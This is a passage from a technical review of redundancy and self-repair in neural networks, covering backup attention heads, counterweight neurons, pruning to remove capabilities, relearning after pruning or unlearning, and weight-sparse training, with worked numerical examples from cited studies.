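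Real backups are easier to detect than this. In GPT-2 small, the new score detected backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.941. In the intact model, the best method that examined heads one at a time reached only 0.665, but looking for heads whose activity rose and fell with the name movers' activity reached 0.93. Ranking heads by how strongly they attended to the right name reached 0.96, although this requires knowing what the circuit does.

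The method would also be less useful in practice than its ROC-AUC of 0.941 suggests. With only 8 backups among 141 candidates, a method can rank most heads correctly and still place several non-backups near the top. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were known backups.

Even so, adding those eight heads made the description of the circuit more complete. The researchers measured how much removing the name movers changed the gap between the two names, first in the full model and then with only the circuit's heads active. Adding the eight heads reduced the difference between these two changes, which they call incompleteness, from 0.47 to 0.24. Incompleteness was 0.50 with eight random heads added instead, and 0.30 for the circuit with the known backups.

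Low incompleteness doesn't guarantee that a circuit contains the right heads. Choosing heads by their importance after the name movers were removed, without subtracting their importance in the intact model, gave an even lower incompleteness of 0.18, but only one of the top eight heads was a known backup. Removing the chosen heads along with the name movers also matched the effect of removing the known backups less closely.

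The best evidence that the backups have a real effect comes from ablating groups of heads. Removing the three name movers reduced the gap of 2.57 by only 0.28, removing only the eight backups reduced it by 0.30, and removing all eleven heads reduced it by 1.30. Removing the backups therefore reduced the gap by 0.30 when the name movers were present and by 1.02 when they were already gone.

The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. Across twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the score and the amount of repair each head carried was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12. In each of eight other language models, after the researchers removed the main induction heads, removing ten more heads chosen by the score did more damage than removing ten random heads. But on average, a gradient-based method applied to the intact model found heads that were at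 least as important.

### Opposition already present in the intact model

Ahmad and colleagues argue that researchers have mistaken a steady relationship between components for a reaction to damage. An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with and without a signal, so it can't distinguish a component that suddenly switches on from one that always responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually.

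They measured the strength of the signal on the scale described in the previous section, which they call the dose and write as λ. Let a be a neuron's output on one statement, a′ its output on the opposite statement, and m the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron's output to v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a).

As before, λ runs from 1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed).

Ahmad and colleagues asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They call these neurons the core. They then studied 81 directions that the core could influence, choosing ones whose weights raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsehood. A direction is a fixed pattern that a component adds to the residual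 stream. Most of the 81 were the outputs of single neurons.

At each dose, they measured a direction's contribution, E, by replacing its activity with its activity on the opposite statement and seeing how much of the model's lead for the right verdict disappeared. They found that E roughly follows

E = own + γλ.

Here, "own" is what the direction contributes when the core's signal is gone, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to that signal. A direction with negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes less to the verdict as the core's signal gets stronger, while one with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

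A deletion can look like recruitment even when no component becomes active in response. Suppose a counterweight has own = 0 and γ = −1, while the core contributes 3λ. In the intact model, λ = 1, so the core adds 3, the counterweight subtracts 1, and the right verdict leads by 2. Deleting the signal sets λ to 0, which makes both contributions 0. The core's direct effect falls by 3 but the lead falls by only 2, which gives a self-repair of 1. The counterweight appears to have supplied this 1 because its contribution rose from −1 to 0, but it has only stopped subtracting and adds nothing to the verdict.

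A neuron in Gemma behaved much like this. In the intact model, it reduced the lead for the right verdict by 1.42 on true statements and 0.72 on false ones. According to the fitted line, it would still reduce the lead by 0.33 and 0.10, respectively, if the core's signal were removed. It increased the lead, by 0.47 and 0.61, only when the researchers reversed the signal.

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though this ratio probably depends on how Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5, where it explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

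This is good evidence for a gradual response, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly linear. A slightly curved line predicted the responses to new doses better than a straight one, and the response levelled off when the researchers pushed the signal beyond full reversal. They also studied only one task, with the answer always in the same position.

Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons that Ahmad and colleagues checked, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. It also couldn't have made a neuron switch from opposing a verdict to supporting it, since rescaling doesn't change a contribution's sign. These results are compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30%, which came from deleting components. Ahmad and colleagues instead reversed a signal, which puts another signal in its place, so the residual stream needn't shrink as it does after a deletion.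 They recommend controlling for normalization whenever researchers delete a component.

### The two accounts in the name-completion circuit

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their law on GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. They varied the signal in two layer 9 name movers by exchanging the two names. Ten of the circuit's heads were in later layers and could react. Seven of these followed the law, all as counterweights: five backups, the third name mover and head 10.7, the copy-suppression head. Head 10.7 was the strongest, with a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next one.

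Two backups showed no measurable response. The other suppressing head's response was nonlinear, but became nearly linear when the researchers controlled head 10.7 together with the name movers. The count of seven passing heads depends partly on the method, since all ten passed when the researchers chose the replacement values differently.

They conclude from this that the reported backup behaviour is the release of a coupling that was already active. Whether this rules out spare capacity depends on the "own" term. The table below shows what three imaginary components would contribute as the signal weakens.

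| Component | Intact, λ = 1 | Half strength, λ = 0.5 | Signal gone, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure counterweight (own = 0, γ = −1) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Gradual backup (own = 1, γ = −1) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Backup with a sudden switch | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each component's contribution rises by 1, so an ordinary ablation measures the same amount of self-repair in each. Ahmad and colleagues would class both the pure counterweight and the gradual backup as counterweights because both have a negative slope, but only the backup supports the answer once the signal is gone.

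The group ablations show that the known backups in GPT-2 small must, as a group, have a positive "own" term, so they aren't pure counterweights. Removing the eight backups from the intact model reduced the gap between the names by 0.30, and removing them after the name movers had been removed reduced it by another 1.02. If they were pure counterweights, the first removal would have widened the gap and the second would have changed nothing.

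The backups don't seem to switch on suddenly either. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, from full strength to zero. The average harm from also ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. These increases are almost equal, which supports Ahmad and colleagues on the shape of the response.

The two accounts are therefore compatible for gradual backups. Even the perfectly hidden backup in the proof would follow the law if q could take values between 0 and 1, because the effect of ablating it would be 1 − q, a straight line with own = 1 and γ = −1. The law doesn't cover a component that has no coupling in the intact model and switches on only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues call this "genuine gating" and say their results don't rule it out.

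The test at the end of the previous section, which holds heads at their intact outputs, can't separate the accounts. A pure counterweight held this way would keep subtracting 1 after the core was gone, so the model would do worse, just as it would if a backup couldn't react. The co-ablation score is more informative, because the effect of ablating a pure counterweight shrinks from 1 to 0 once the core is gone, which gives the counterweight a negative score. But the score ignores the signs of the effects, so it could miss a component that changes from subtracting 0.5 to adding 0.5.

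The results for head 10.6 are harder to reconcile. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, its direct contribution to the gap tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues found almost no response in the same head, with a slope of −0.012 and a standard error of 0.007. The different interventions may explain this. Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the names, which leaves the name movers still writing a name, though the wrong one, so a backup that responds when no name has been written would respond little.

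Both mechanisms seem to contribute to the repair in this circuit. Removing the name movers raised the backups' total direct contribution to the gap from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads, which include the two suppressing heads, from −0.77 to 0.39. Each group supplied about half of the increase, which is roughly consistent with the 39% that McDougall and colleagues attributed to the suppressing heads alone.

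### Spare capacity or released opposition

The distinction matters for anyone trying to remove an ability. With a pure counterweight, deleting the core reduced the lead from 2 to 0. The self-repair of 1 preserved none of the function, because the function was in the core. The core's direct effect of 3 overstated its importance, since the model lost only 2 when the core was deleted.

If the core instead contributes 1 and a gradual backup takes over when the core is gone, self-repair is also 1, but the lead doesn't change. The ability is still there, and removing that ability means finding the backup as well. Only this kind of self-repair counts as redundancy and shows that the function was less specialized than it looked.

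Someone who mistook the counterweight for a backup could also make an ability stronger. Deleting the counterweight while the core was still in place would increase the lead from 2 to 3.

Ahmad and colleagues tested only self-repair, but they conjecture that counterweights might also explain why some behaviours partly return after researchers suppress them or try to make a model unlearn them. For a particular deletion, the most direct check is to ablate the compensating components too. If the ability gets worse, those components were supporting it, and if it doesn't, they had probably only stopped opposing it.

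## Removing a capability by pruning the units that serve it

Suppose a developer wants a language model that can't write code. They rank its neurons by how much each one matters for code and permanently delete the top few percent. Redundancy can defeat this plan in three ways. The deleted neurons may have copies elsewhere. Other parts of the model may compensate for a neuron when the developer tests it, so important neurons rank too low. Even if the deletion works, further training may rebuild the ability from the neurons that remain.

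A more thorough search could find the redundant copies, and a better ranking of units could account for compensation by other units. Neither would necessarily prevent relearning, because a network can learn a capability even if it retains no trace of it.

### Several neurons for one fact

The clearest evidence of leftover copies comes from simple facts, such as that the capital of Tanzania is Dodoma. Dai and colleagues proposed in 2022 that particular MLP neurons store such facts, and called them knowledge neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for facts that survive the loss of any one of these neurons:

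1. They found a fact's knowledge neurons by raising each neuron's activity gradually from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adding up the effect on the right answer's probability.
2. They suppressed each of these neurons on its own and kept the ones whose loss barely lowered the probability.
3. They suppressed the remaining neurons in pairs and recorded the pairs whose joint loss lowered it a lot.

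The neurons in these pairs are called degenerate knowledge neurons. They appeared in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in multilingual models, so storing the fact in another language isn't the only reason for the extra neurons.

Testing only pairs kept the search manageable, since ten neurons form 45 pairs but 1,023 possible groups, but it missed any fact that depends on larger groups. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, removed this limit by clustering each fact's knowledge neurons by the strength of the connections between them. They then kept the clusters that could produce the answer on their own. In GPT-2, suppressing some of a fact's clusters lowered the answer's probability by 9.3% on average, while suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.6%. For facts with four clusters, the drops were 12% and 92%.

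To delete such a fact, a developer would have to find every cluster, and even that may not be enough. A fall of 55.6% leaves the answer with 44% of its original probability, so on average the model also had support for the fact outside the clusters.

These tests don't prove that the neurons hold independent copies of the fact. Suppose the right answer's logit is 5 higher than its only rival's, and two neurons each contribute 3 to that lead. The answer's probability is 99.3%. Suppressing one neuron cuts the lead to 2 and the probability to 88%, but suppressing both cuts the lead to −1 and the probability to 27%. The pair looks degenerate even though each neuron makes its own contribution and neither replaces the other. Measuring the lead instead of the probability would show this, because the lead falls by 3 for each neuron suppressed. Whether the neurons hold copies or make separate contributions,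 deleting one doesn't remove the fact.

### Rankings that mislead

When a unit has a good backup, a ranking based on single ablations places both near the bottom. The co-ablation score in *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore measures a unit's importance again after the main units are removed. To avoid ablating thousands of neurons one by one, many researchers, including Dai and colleagues, rank them by gradients instead, which introduces other errors.

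*Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated Dai and colleagues' method on 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons were among the top 20 on at least 16 of the prompts, whereas a method that finds neurons storing particular facts should select different ones for "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 to zero, as a developer might do to remove a fact, raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8 percentage points. *Darkness Visible* concludes that these neurons direct the model towards function words, such as "the", and that attention layers supply the fact.

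Twenty prompts and one layer are too few to dismiss knowledge neurons in general, and the paper leaves open whether the same is true of BERT. Suppressing all of the clusters in GPT-2 lowered the answer's probability, so they clearly supported it. But the result is a good reason to check the effect of deleting a group of neurons before trusting the ranking used to choose them.

Knowing where a fact is stored may also say little about where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two for 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they used causal tracing:

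1. Give the model a prompt about, say, the Space Needle, which it completes with "Seattle" with a probability of 92%.
2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle", which cuts the probability to 0.1%.
3. Restore the original activity of a few neighbouring MLP layers and see how much of the probability returns.

They then used a method called ROME to edit one layer's weights so that the model would give a false answer, and repeated this at different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where the method's developers recommend editing, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there.

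ROME worked so well in most layers that it left little variation for tracing to explain. At layer 6, it achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the false answer's probability. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by making the right answer less likely. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

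To explain this, Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer could then override what the model has retrieved in others, because editing, unlike deletion, can write new information into the weights. The location of a fact may therefore matter more for pruning than for editing, but Hase and colleagues did not test pruning.

### Pruning in small steps

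Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove a much broader ability. Their method, selective pruning, looks for neurons that are more active on code than on general text. They gave each neuron the score

score = importance for code / (importance for general text + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They tried several measures of importance. The most reliable was the neuron's average absolute activity, which treats an output of −2 like an output of 2.

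A neuron whose activation averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on general text scores about 3. Another that averages 2.0 on code and 1.0 on general text scores only 2, so it stays in the model longer even though it is more active on code. The rule is meant to remove coding ability while protecting other abilities.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on samples of code and general text and record every neuron's activity.
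2. Calculate the scores and delete the top 2% of the feed-forward neurons (the ordinary neurons in the MLP blocks).
3. Measure how well the pruned model predicts the next token in each kind of text.
4. Run the pruned model on the samples again, calculate new scores and delete another 2%.

Pochinkov and Schoots recalculated the scores because McGrath and colleagues had found that other parts of a model can take over after an ablation. Suppose a backup neuron averages 0.01 on both kinds of text. Its score is about 1, so it survives the first round. If its average on code rises to 0.5 once the main neurons are gone, its score rises to about 50 and the next round removes it.

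The gain from pruning in steps was small. In OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta, deleting the same number of neurons in one step worked slightly better at first, by a margin that could have been chance. Later on, accuracy on code under one-step pruning sometimes rose as the researchers deleted more neurons. Counterweights might explain this, because the score doesn't measure whether a neuron helps or hinders the right prediction, so pruning can remove neurons that suppress code as well as ones that support it.

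The method reduced accuracy on code more than accuracy on general text, but it harmed both. In the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, accuracy on general text fell by 5% when accuracy on code was reduced by about 35%, and by 20% when accuracy on code was reduced by about 80%. Removing the ability to handle Python while keeping other programming languages was harder.

### The dropout comparison

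Pochinkov and Schoots found that dropout made code easier to separate from other abilities. They had expected it to make code harder to separate, by making neurons more redundant. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text at any stage of pruning. "Attention neurons" are individual numbers inside an attention head, just before the head produces its output.

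| Model | Drop rate | Activation function | Gap, feed-forward neurons | Gap, attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | ReLU | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 0.1 | GeLU | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 0.1 | GeLU | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | None | GeLU | 46.2 | 46.6 |

Pythia, the only model trained without dropout, had the smallest gap for feed-forward neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialized, and that adding it to attention neurons might make those more specialized too.

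This is weak evidence about dropout because only one of the four models lacks it, and the models also differ in other ways. Galactica was trained mainly on scientific writing, and RoBERTa was trained to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. Pythia was trained on The Pile, which also supplied the general text in this experiment. Any of these differences could affect how easily code separates from other abilities. The activation function probably isn't the whole explanation, since Galactica and RoBERTa use GeLU (a smoother version of ReLU), as Pythia does, but had larger gaps.

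For attention neurons, however, Pythia had the largest gap of the four models. If dropout does cause the pattern, it may have changed which parts of the model specialize in code rather than making the model more specialized overall. It is also unclear how dropout would act on the pruned neurons. If these models apply dropout to a block's output, as the original Transformer does, it never switched off the feed-forward neurons that Pochinkov and Schoots pruned.

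The comparison also seems to conflict with the better controlled finding that MEND, which edits weights using gradients, changed facts more easily in BERT models trained without dropout. Both results could be right if dropout makes an ability easier to remove by pruning but a fact harder to edit. This could happen if dropout produces clusters of near-copies, as Lange and colleagues inferred in their digit networks. If a cluster of 16 neurons served code, all 16 would have similar activity and therefore similar scores, so selective pruning would tend to delete them together. If a similar cluster stored a fact, an edit that changed only a few of its neurons would leave the rest to produce the old answer.

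Nobody has shown that this happened in either experiment. A much fairer test would be to apply selective pruning to Liu and colleagues' Pythia models, which differ only in dropout.

### Relearning after pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots thought that pruning was more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it, but they didn't test this by retraining their models, because of the cost. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) did retrain smaller models in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They first trained DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to label the names of people, places and organizations in news text. They then ranked neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and trained the models on the same task again.

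DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its labels that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

The representation of place names also moved to different layers. Before pruning, the last of DistilBERT's six layers had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After retraining, layer 4 had the largest share, at 20%, and the last layer had only 9%. In GPT-2, the representation spread more evenly across layers.

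The neurons that took over had often responded to similar concepts before. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two passes, its top words included "Palestinian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight, "Bronze" and "Egyptian" had returned, along with "Maltese" and "Malaysian", so the neuron had combined its old role with a new one. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between a neuron's old and new concepts is loose.

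Two passes of retraining could have been enough for DistilBERT to relearn much of the task, even if the pruning had removed everything it knew about place names. The model had needed only three passes to learn the task originally, and retraining used the same labelled examples.

The ranking may also have missed the right neurons in DistilGPT2. Deleting the half most responsive to place names lowered the model's F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues say this is to be expected because random neurons probably don't capture concepts that the task needs, but that would be a reason for random deletion to do less damage.

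To separate leftover knowledge from ordinary learning, researchers need a control model that never had the knowledge. They can train one from scratch without the data to be forgotten, then give it and the pruned model the same extra training. If the pruned model recovers to 40% accuracy and the control reaches 35%, only the 5-point difference suggests that pruning left some knowledge behind.

Newer tests show how much the control matters. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) made an image classifier forget 500 of its training pictures. It also trained a control model without those pictures, then gave it one pass through them, mixed with an equal number of others. The control then classified 94.4% of the 500 pictures correctly, compared with 100% for the original model. It had already classified 91.3% of them correctly before seeing any, because it had learned from similar pictures.

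Forgetting a whole class is a harder test, but control models never trained on the class can gain some accuracy on it too. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), classifiers trained without one of ten classes started at 0% accuracy on the missing class. The paper's relearning method raised this to between 12% and 54%, depending on the class.

Comparisons with a control have given mixed results. *UNO* (2025) tested image-generating networks, giving each model 20 examples of what it had forgotten and 50 training updates. The unlearned models all relearned less than the control on handwritten digits, but all relearned more on photographs of faces. How well a model seemed to have forgotten at first didn't predict how well it would resist relearning.

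In language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten content tends to return after training on harmless text, and attributed this largely to similar syntax in the two. The content's return is stronger evidence of leftover knowledge than Lo and colleagues' result, because the harmless text doesn't contain the missing answers.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) offers a reason for such failures. When researchers train a model to stop giving an answer, some neurons may learn to suppress the answer while the knowledge stays in the weights. Further training can disrupt the suppression. Pruning alone involves no training, so it can't create suppressing neurons this way and may avoid this problem. But pruning can still leave copies of the knowledge behind, and these newer tests mostly concern removal by training.

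An erased fact can even return without retraining. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, removed facts one after another from three small language models, using weight edits that subtract the estimated trace of each fact. In Qwen2-0.5B, the average probability of the right answer about the Eiffel Tower's location fell from about 95% to 0.01%. It rose to 0.5% after he removed a fact about the Colosseum and to 0.8% after he removed one about insulin. (These are geometric averages over the answer's tokens.)

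An answer with a probability of 0.8% is still mostly gone, and the effect was weak in TinyLlama, which had barely learned the fact. Schessl used only six facts and one main order of removal. But the result suggests testing a removed ability again after every later edit, even an unrelated one.

### What more thorough removal costs

Each way of making removal more thorough risks damaging abilities that the developer wants to keep. Re-ranking the neurons after every step is the least risky, because it changes which neurons are removed without changing how many. Its main drawback is the extra computing time, since the model has to process the samples again at each step.

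Deleting backups along with the main units is riskier. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers in GPT-2 small also move names in ordinary text, so deleting them would affect more than the name-completion task. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about degenerate knowledge neurons. Two neurons may both support one fact while each also supports a different fact, so deleting both would remove the shared fact and damage the other two.

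The problem grows with the number of things to remove. In *Forget-It-All*, Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) removed up to ten concepts at once from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion by pruning individual connections instead of whole neurons. Deleting every connection that responded to any of the concepts severely degraded the images, because many of these connections also contributed to generating images in general. They therefore kept connections that responded to a large share of the concepts. With ten concepts and a threshold of one half, for example, they would keep any connection that responded to five or more.

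This method pruned less than 0.3% of the weights and preserved image quality. But a spared connection may still carry part of a concept the developer wanted to remove. Training that assigns functions to units in advance tries to avoid this choice by limiting how much functions share units.

Deleting larger units would remove any copies inside them, but it can be much less selective. Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned whole attention heads, scoring each head by the typical importance of its neurons. They measured accuracy more leniently, ignoring the 50 most common tokens and counting a prediction as right if the true token was among the model's top ten. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the accuracy losses on code and general text was 15.1 points for whole heads, compared with 37.6 for attention neurons and 65.6 for feed-forward neurons. Li and Subramani similarly found specialization in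 individual neurons but hardly any in whole heads and MLP blocks.

Redundancy can also help whoever is removing a capability. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, made image classifiers forget a class by disconnecting the neurons most relevant to it in a single layer near the output. They say the other classes largely survived because the network had redundant paths for them. However, the earlier layers stay intact, including any that detect features of the forgotten class, which would presumably make the class easier to relearn.

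The damage to other abilities can be small if the target is narrow. Pochinkov and Schoots completely removed the class "rocket" from an image classifier, and its accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 89.4%. They also pruned 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in LLaMA 2 7B to stop it from writing toxic comments. The share of toxic comments fell from 1.5% to zero, while accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 33.6% to 33.0%.

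But a second pruning round of the same size could reduce the model's MMLU accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect that round deleted a few critical feed-forward neurons with very large activity. A developer who kept pruning to remove the last copies of a capability could easily run into the same problem.

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) objects that the effect of pruning on a model's overall abilities is unknown, and adjusts the activity of neurons instead of deleting them. Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) provide some evidence about this effect in *Modularity in Transformers*. They pruned Mistral 7B separately for each of 19 kinds of text, stopping when accuracy on that kind had fallen by about 20%, then tested each pruned model on the other 18 kinds and on the subjects in MMLU.

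Pruning for code left accuracy on biology text at 99% of its original level, but reduced it to 86% on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of code. Pruning for medical research papers reduced accuracy on professional medicine questions to 65%. This was a larger drop than on the papers themselves, though the two tests aren't directly comparable.

Some of the damage was hard to predict. Pruning aimed at philosophy papers lowered accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44%, whereas pruning aimed at the proceedings lowered it only to 78%. In a second model, an image classifier, Pochinkov and colleagues found that pruning became much less selective when they aimed for a loss of 80% instead of 50%. They think the attention layers, which they hadn't pruned, were still supplying too much information about the target class.

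## Redundancy when width, weights or activity are limited

Pruning a finished model means dealing with the copies that training left in it. A developer could instead try to prevent copies by training the network with a limit on its width, its number of non-zero weights, or the number of units active at once. Copies use up limited capacity in each case, so whether a network still makes them depends on how much capacity each copy uses and how much protection it provides.

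### What a copy costs

As an illustration, take the linear theory of dropout and add a price for each unit. Spreading a fixed function of strength 1 over r units cuts the dropout penalty to λ/r, where λ is 1 at a drop rate of 0.5 and about 0.11 at a drop rate of 0.1. If every unit in use also adds a fixed cost c, the total is

λ/r + cr.

This is lowest when r is the square root of λ/c. With c = 0.01, the best number of units is 10 at a drop rate of 0.5 and about 3 at a drop rate of 0.1. Because of the square root, quadrupling the per-unit penalty c halves that number.

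The usual penalties on weights discourage copying less than the fixed penalty does. Suppose each unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight of equal size. To contribute 1/r, the unit needs both weights to be 1/√r. Weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights, which add up to 2 however many units there are, so copying doesn't change the penalty in this simple case. An L1 penalty uses the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 2√r and rises from 2 for one unit to about 6.3 for ten. If an L1 penalty of strength 0.01 replaces the fixed penalty, the best numbers of units are about 22 and 5, because smaller copies each add a smaller penalty.

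A limit on the number of non-zero weights is closer to a fixed requirement for each copy. A copy needs at least one incoming and one outgoing weight, and every non-zero weight counts in full toward the limit, however small it is.

### Fewer features in narrow networks

A narrow layer has no explicit penalty for using a unit, but a neuron that holds a copy of another neuron's feature has less room for anything else. A layer of 16 neurons holds 16 features if each neuron holds a different one, but only eight if every feature needs two neurons to itself.

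Bereska and colleagues found that dropout lowers the effective number of features, and proposed that this happens because redundant copies compete with features for room. They trained networks with a hidden layer of 16 to 128 neurons on three parity tasks, each of which was to determine whether the number of 1s among four bits is odd or even. As the drop rate rose from 0 to 0.9, the effective number of features fell steadily, by up to half. It fell most sharply in the narrow networks, as expected if room is the constraint.

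However, accuracy fell too, so some features may be missing because the networks no longer did certain tasks well. The measure can also fall without any feature disappearing, if a few features come to dominate the activity. Bereska and colleagues call the result exploratory.

Dropout could also reduce superposition without creating copies. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store features that rarely occur together. It can store five by giving each a direction, evenly spaced like spokes on a wheel. The features at 72° and 288° have the same horizontal coordinate, 0.31, and differ only in the vertical one, so they become indistinguishable if the neuron that carries the vertical coordinate drops out. The layer could instead store four features, using the positive and negative values of each neuron. Losing a neuron then removes two features and leaves the other two intact.

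When features are rare, tiny autoencoders trained with dropout seem to move towards an arrangement in which each feature depends on a single neuron, which makes the feature easy to delete. A narrow network may therefore respond to dropout by storing fewer features more separately, rather than by copying them. When features are common and differ in importance, however, dropout can slightly increase the overlap between them.

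### Clustered weights

Dropout might work against a limit on weights, since it encourages each neuron to draw on many earlier ones. Filan, Casper and colleagues combined the two in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, then pruned 90% of the weights during further training. To measure clustering, they divided the neurons into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak connections between groups, using only the weights and not what the neurons respond to.

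An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), divided networks into four clusters and measured the share of each cluster's connection weight that led outside it. That share averaged about 60% in untrained networks. In pruned networks, it was 50% without dropout and 46% with it for MNIST, and 47% and 43% for Fashion-MNIST. Dropout and pruning both made the weights more clustered, though the clusters were still far from separate.

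Pruning increases clustering partly because a network with fewer connections is easier to cut into groups, which has little to do with what the network learns. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the clustering again. Dropout made fully connected networks more clustered than their shuffled versions, whereas pruning mainly increased clustering in absolute terms. Results for convolutional networks, which apply the same detectors across an image, were mixed. A larger one trained on CIFAR-10 was generally more clustered than its shuffled versions only when trained with both pruning and dropout.

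Clustered weights don't imply specialized units. A network could consist of two disconnected halves that each compute the whole answer. Its weights would be perfectly clustered, but deleting either half would remove no function. The 2020 paper also trained networks to memorize random labels for 3,000 images of random noise, a task with no natural parts to divide among clusters. The networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and after pruning they were about as clustered as the Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout.

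Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, tested the link between clustering and specialization more directly. They divided a layer of 512 neurons in an image classifier into four modules and used a penalty to concentrate the weights within them. They measured how much information the most active module gave about the image's class. Clustering the weights hardly made the modules more specific to particular classes. On a scale from 0 to about 1.39, the score was 0.036 in an ordinary network and 0.049 in the clustered one.

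### Duplicates in weight-sparse transformers

A much stricter limit does seem to make functions easier to isolate. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. At each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, tightening the limit during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also limited activity, usually allowing only a quarter of the units to be active at each point in the network.

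The researchers tested 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything outside the circuit held at its average output. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with no limit on its weights) that predicted code equally well.

Finding a small circuit doesn't rule out duplicates. If three units do the same job, a search for the smallest sufficient circuit can keep one and discard the other two. A better test is to ablate the circuit and leave everything else intact, since any discarded copies could then do the task. When Gao and colleagues did this, performance dropped severely, so any copies outside the circuits weren't good enough to take over.

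Some redundancy survived within the circuits. One circuit counts how deeply lists are nested so that the model can close them with the right number of brackets. An opening bracket activates three channels of the residual stream, and the next step adds them together. Attention layer 2 then writes the nesting depth to another channel, and layer 3 writes nearly the same signal to that channel. Zeroing layer 3's contribution raised the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.004. Replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007, so most of what layer 3 added was already available from layer 2.

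Gao and colleagues removed redundant components by hand and scaled up the remaining ones to compensate. They judged the redundancy harmless but warned that merging components this way can hide superposition.

The circuits also shared parts with the rest of the model. The four main components for closing strings had 41 connections to other parts, and the circuit used nine of them. The rest presumably serve other purposes, so deleting the components might damage other abilities. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other work, though much less than in dense models.

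*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This should make it easier to find the parts of a function, but a weight that has a clear explanation can still have a copy in the same model.

The main drawback of weight-sparse models is the computation they require, which Gao and colleagues estimate at 100 to 1,000 times that of dense models of similar ability. They consider weight-sparse models unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

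### Pruning before unlearning

Making a network sparse after ordinary training takes much less computation. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) pruned most of a network's weights and then made it forget part of its training data. They judged the result by how closely it matched a network retrained from scratch without those data.

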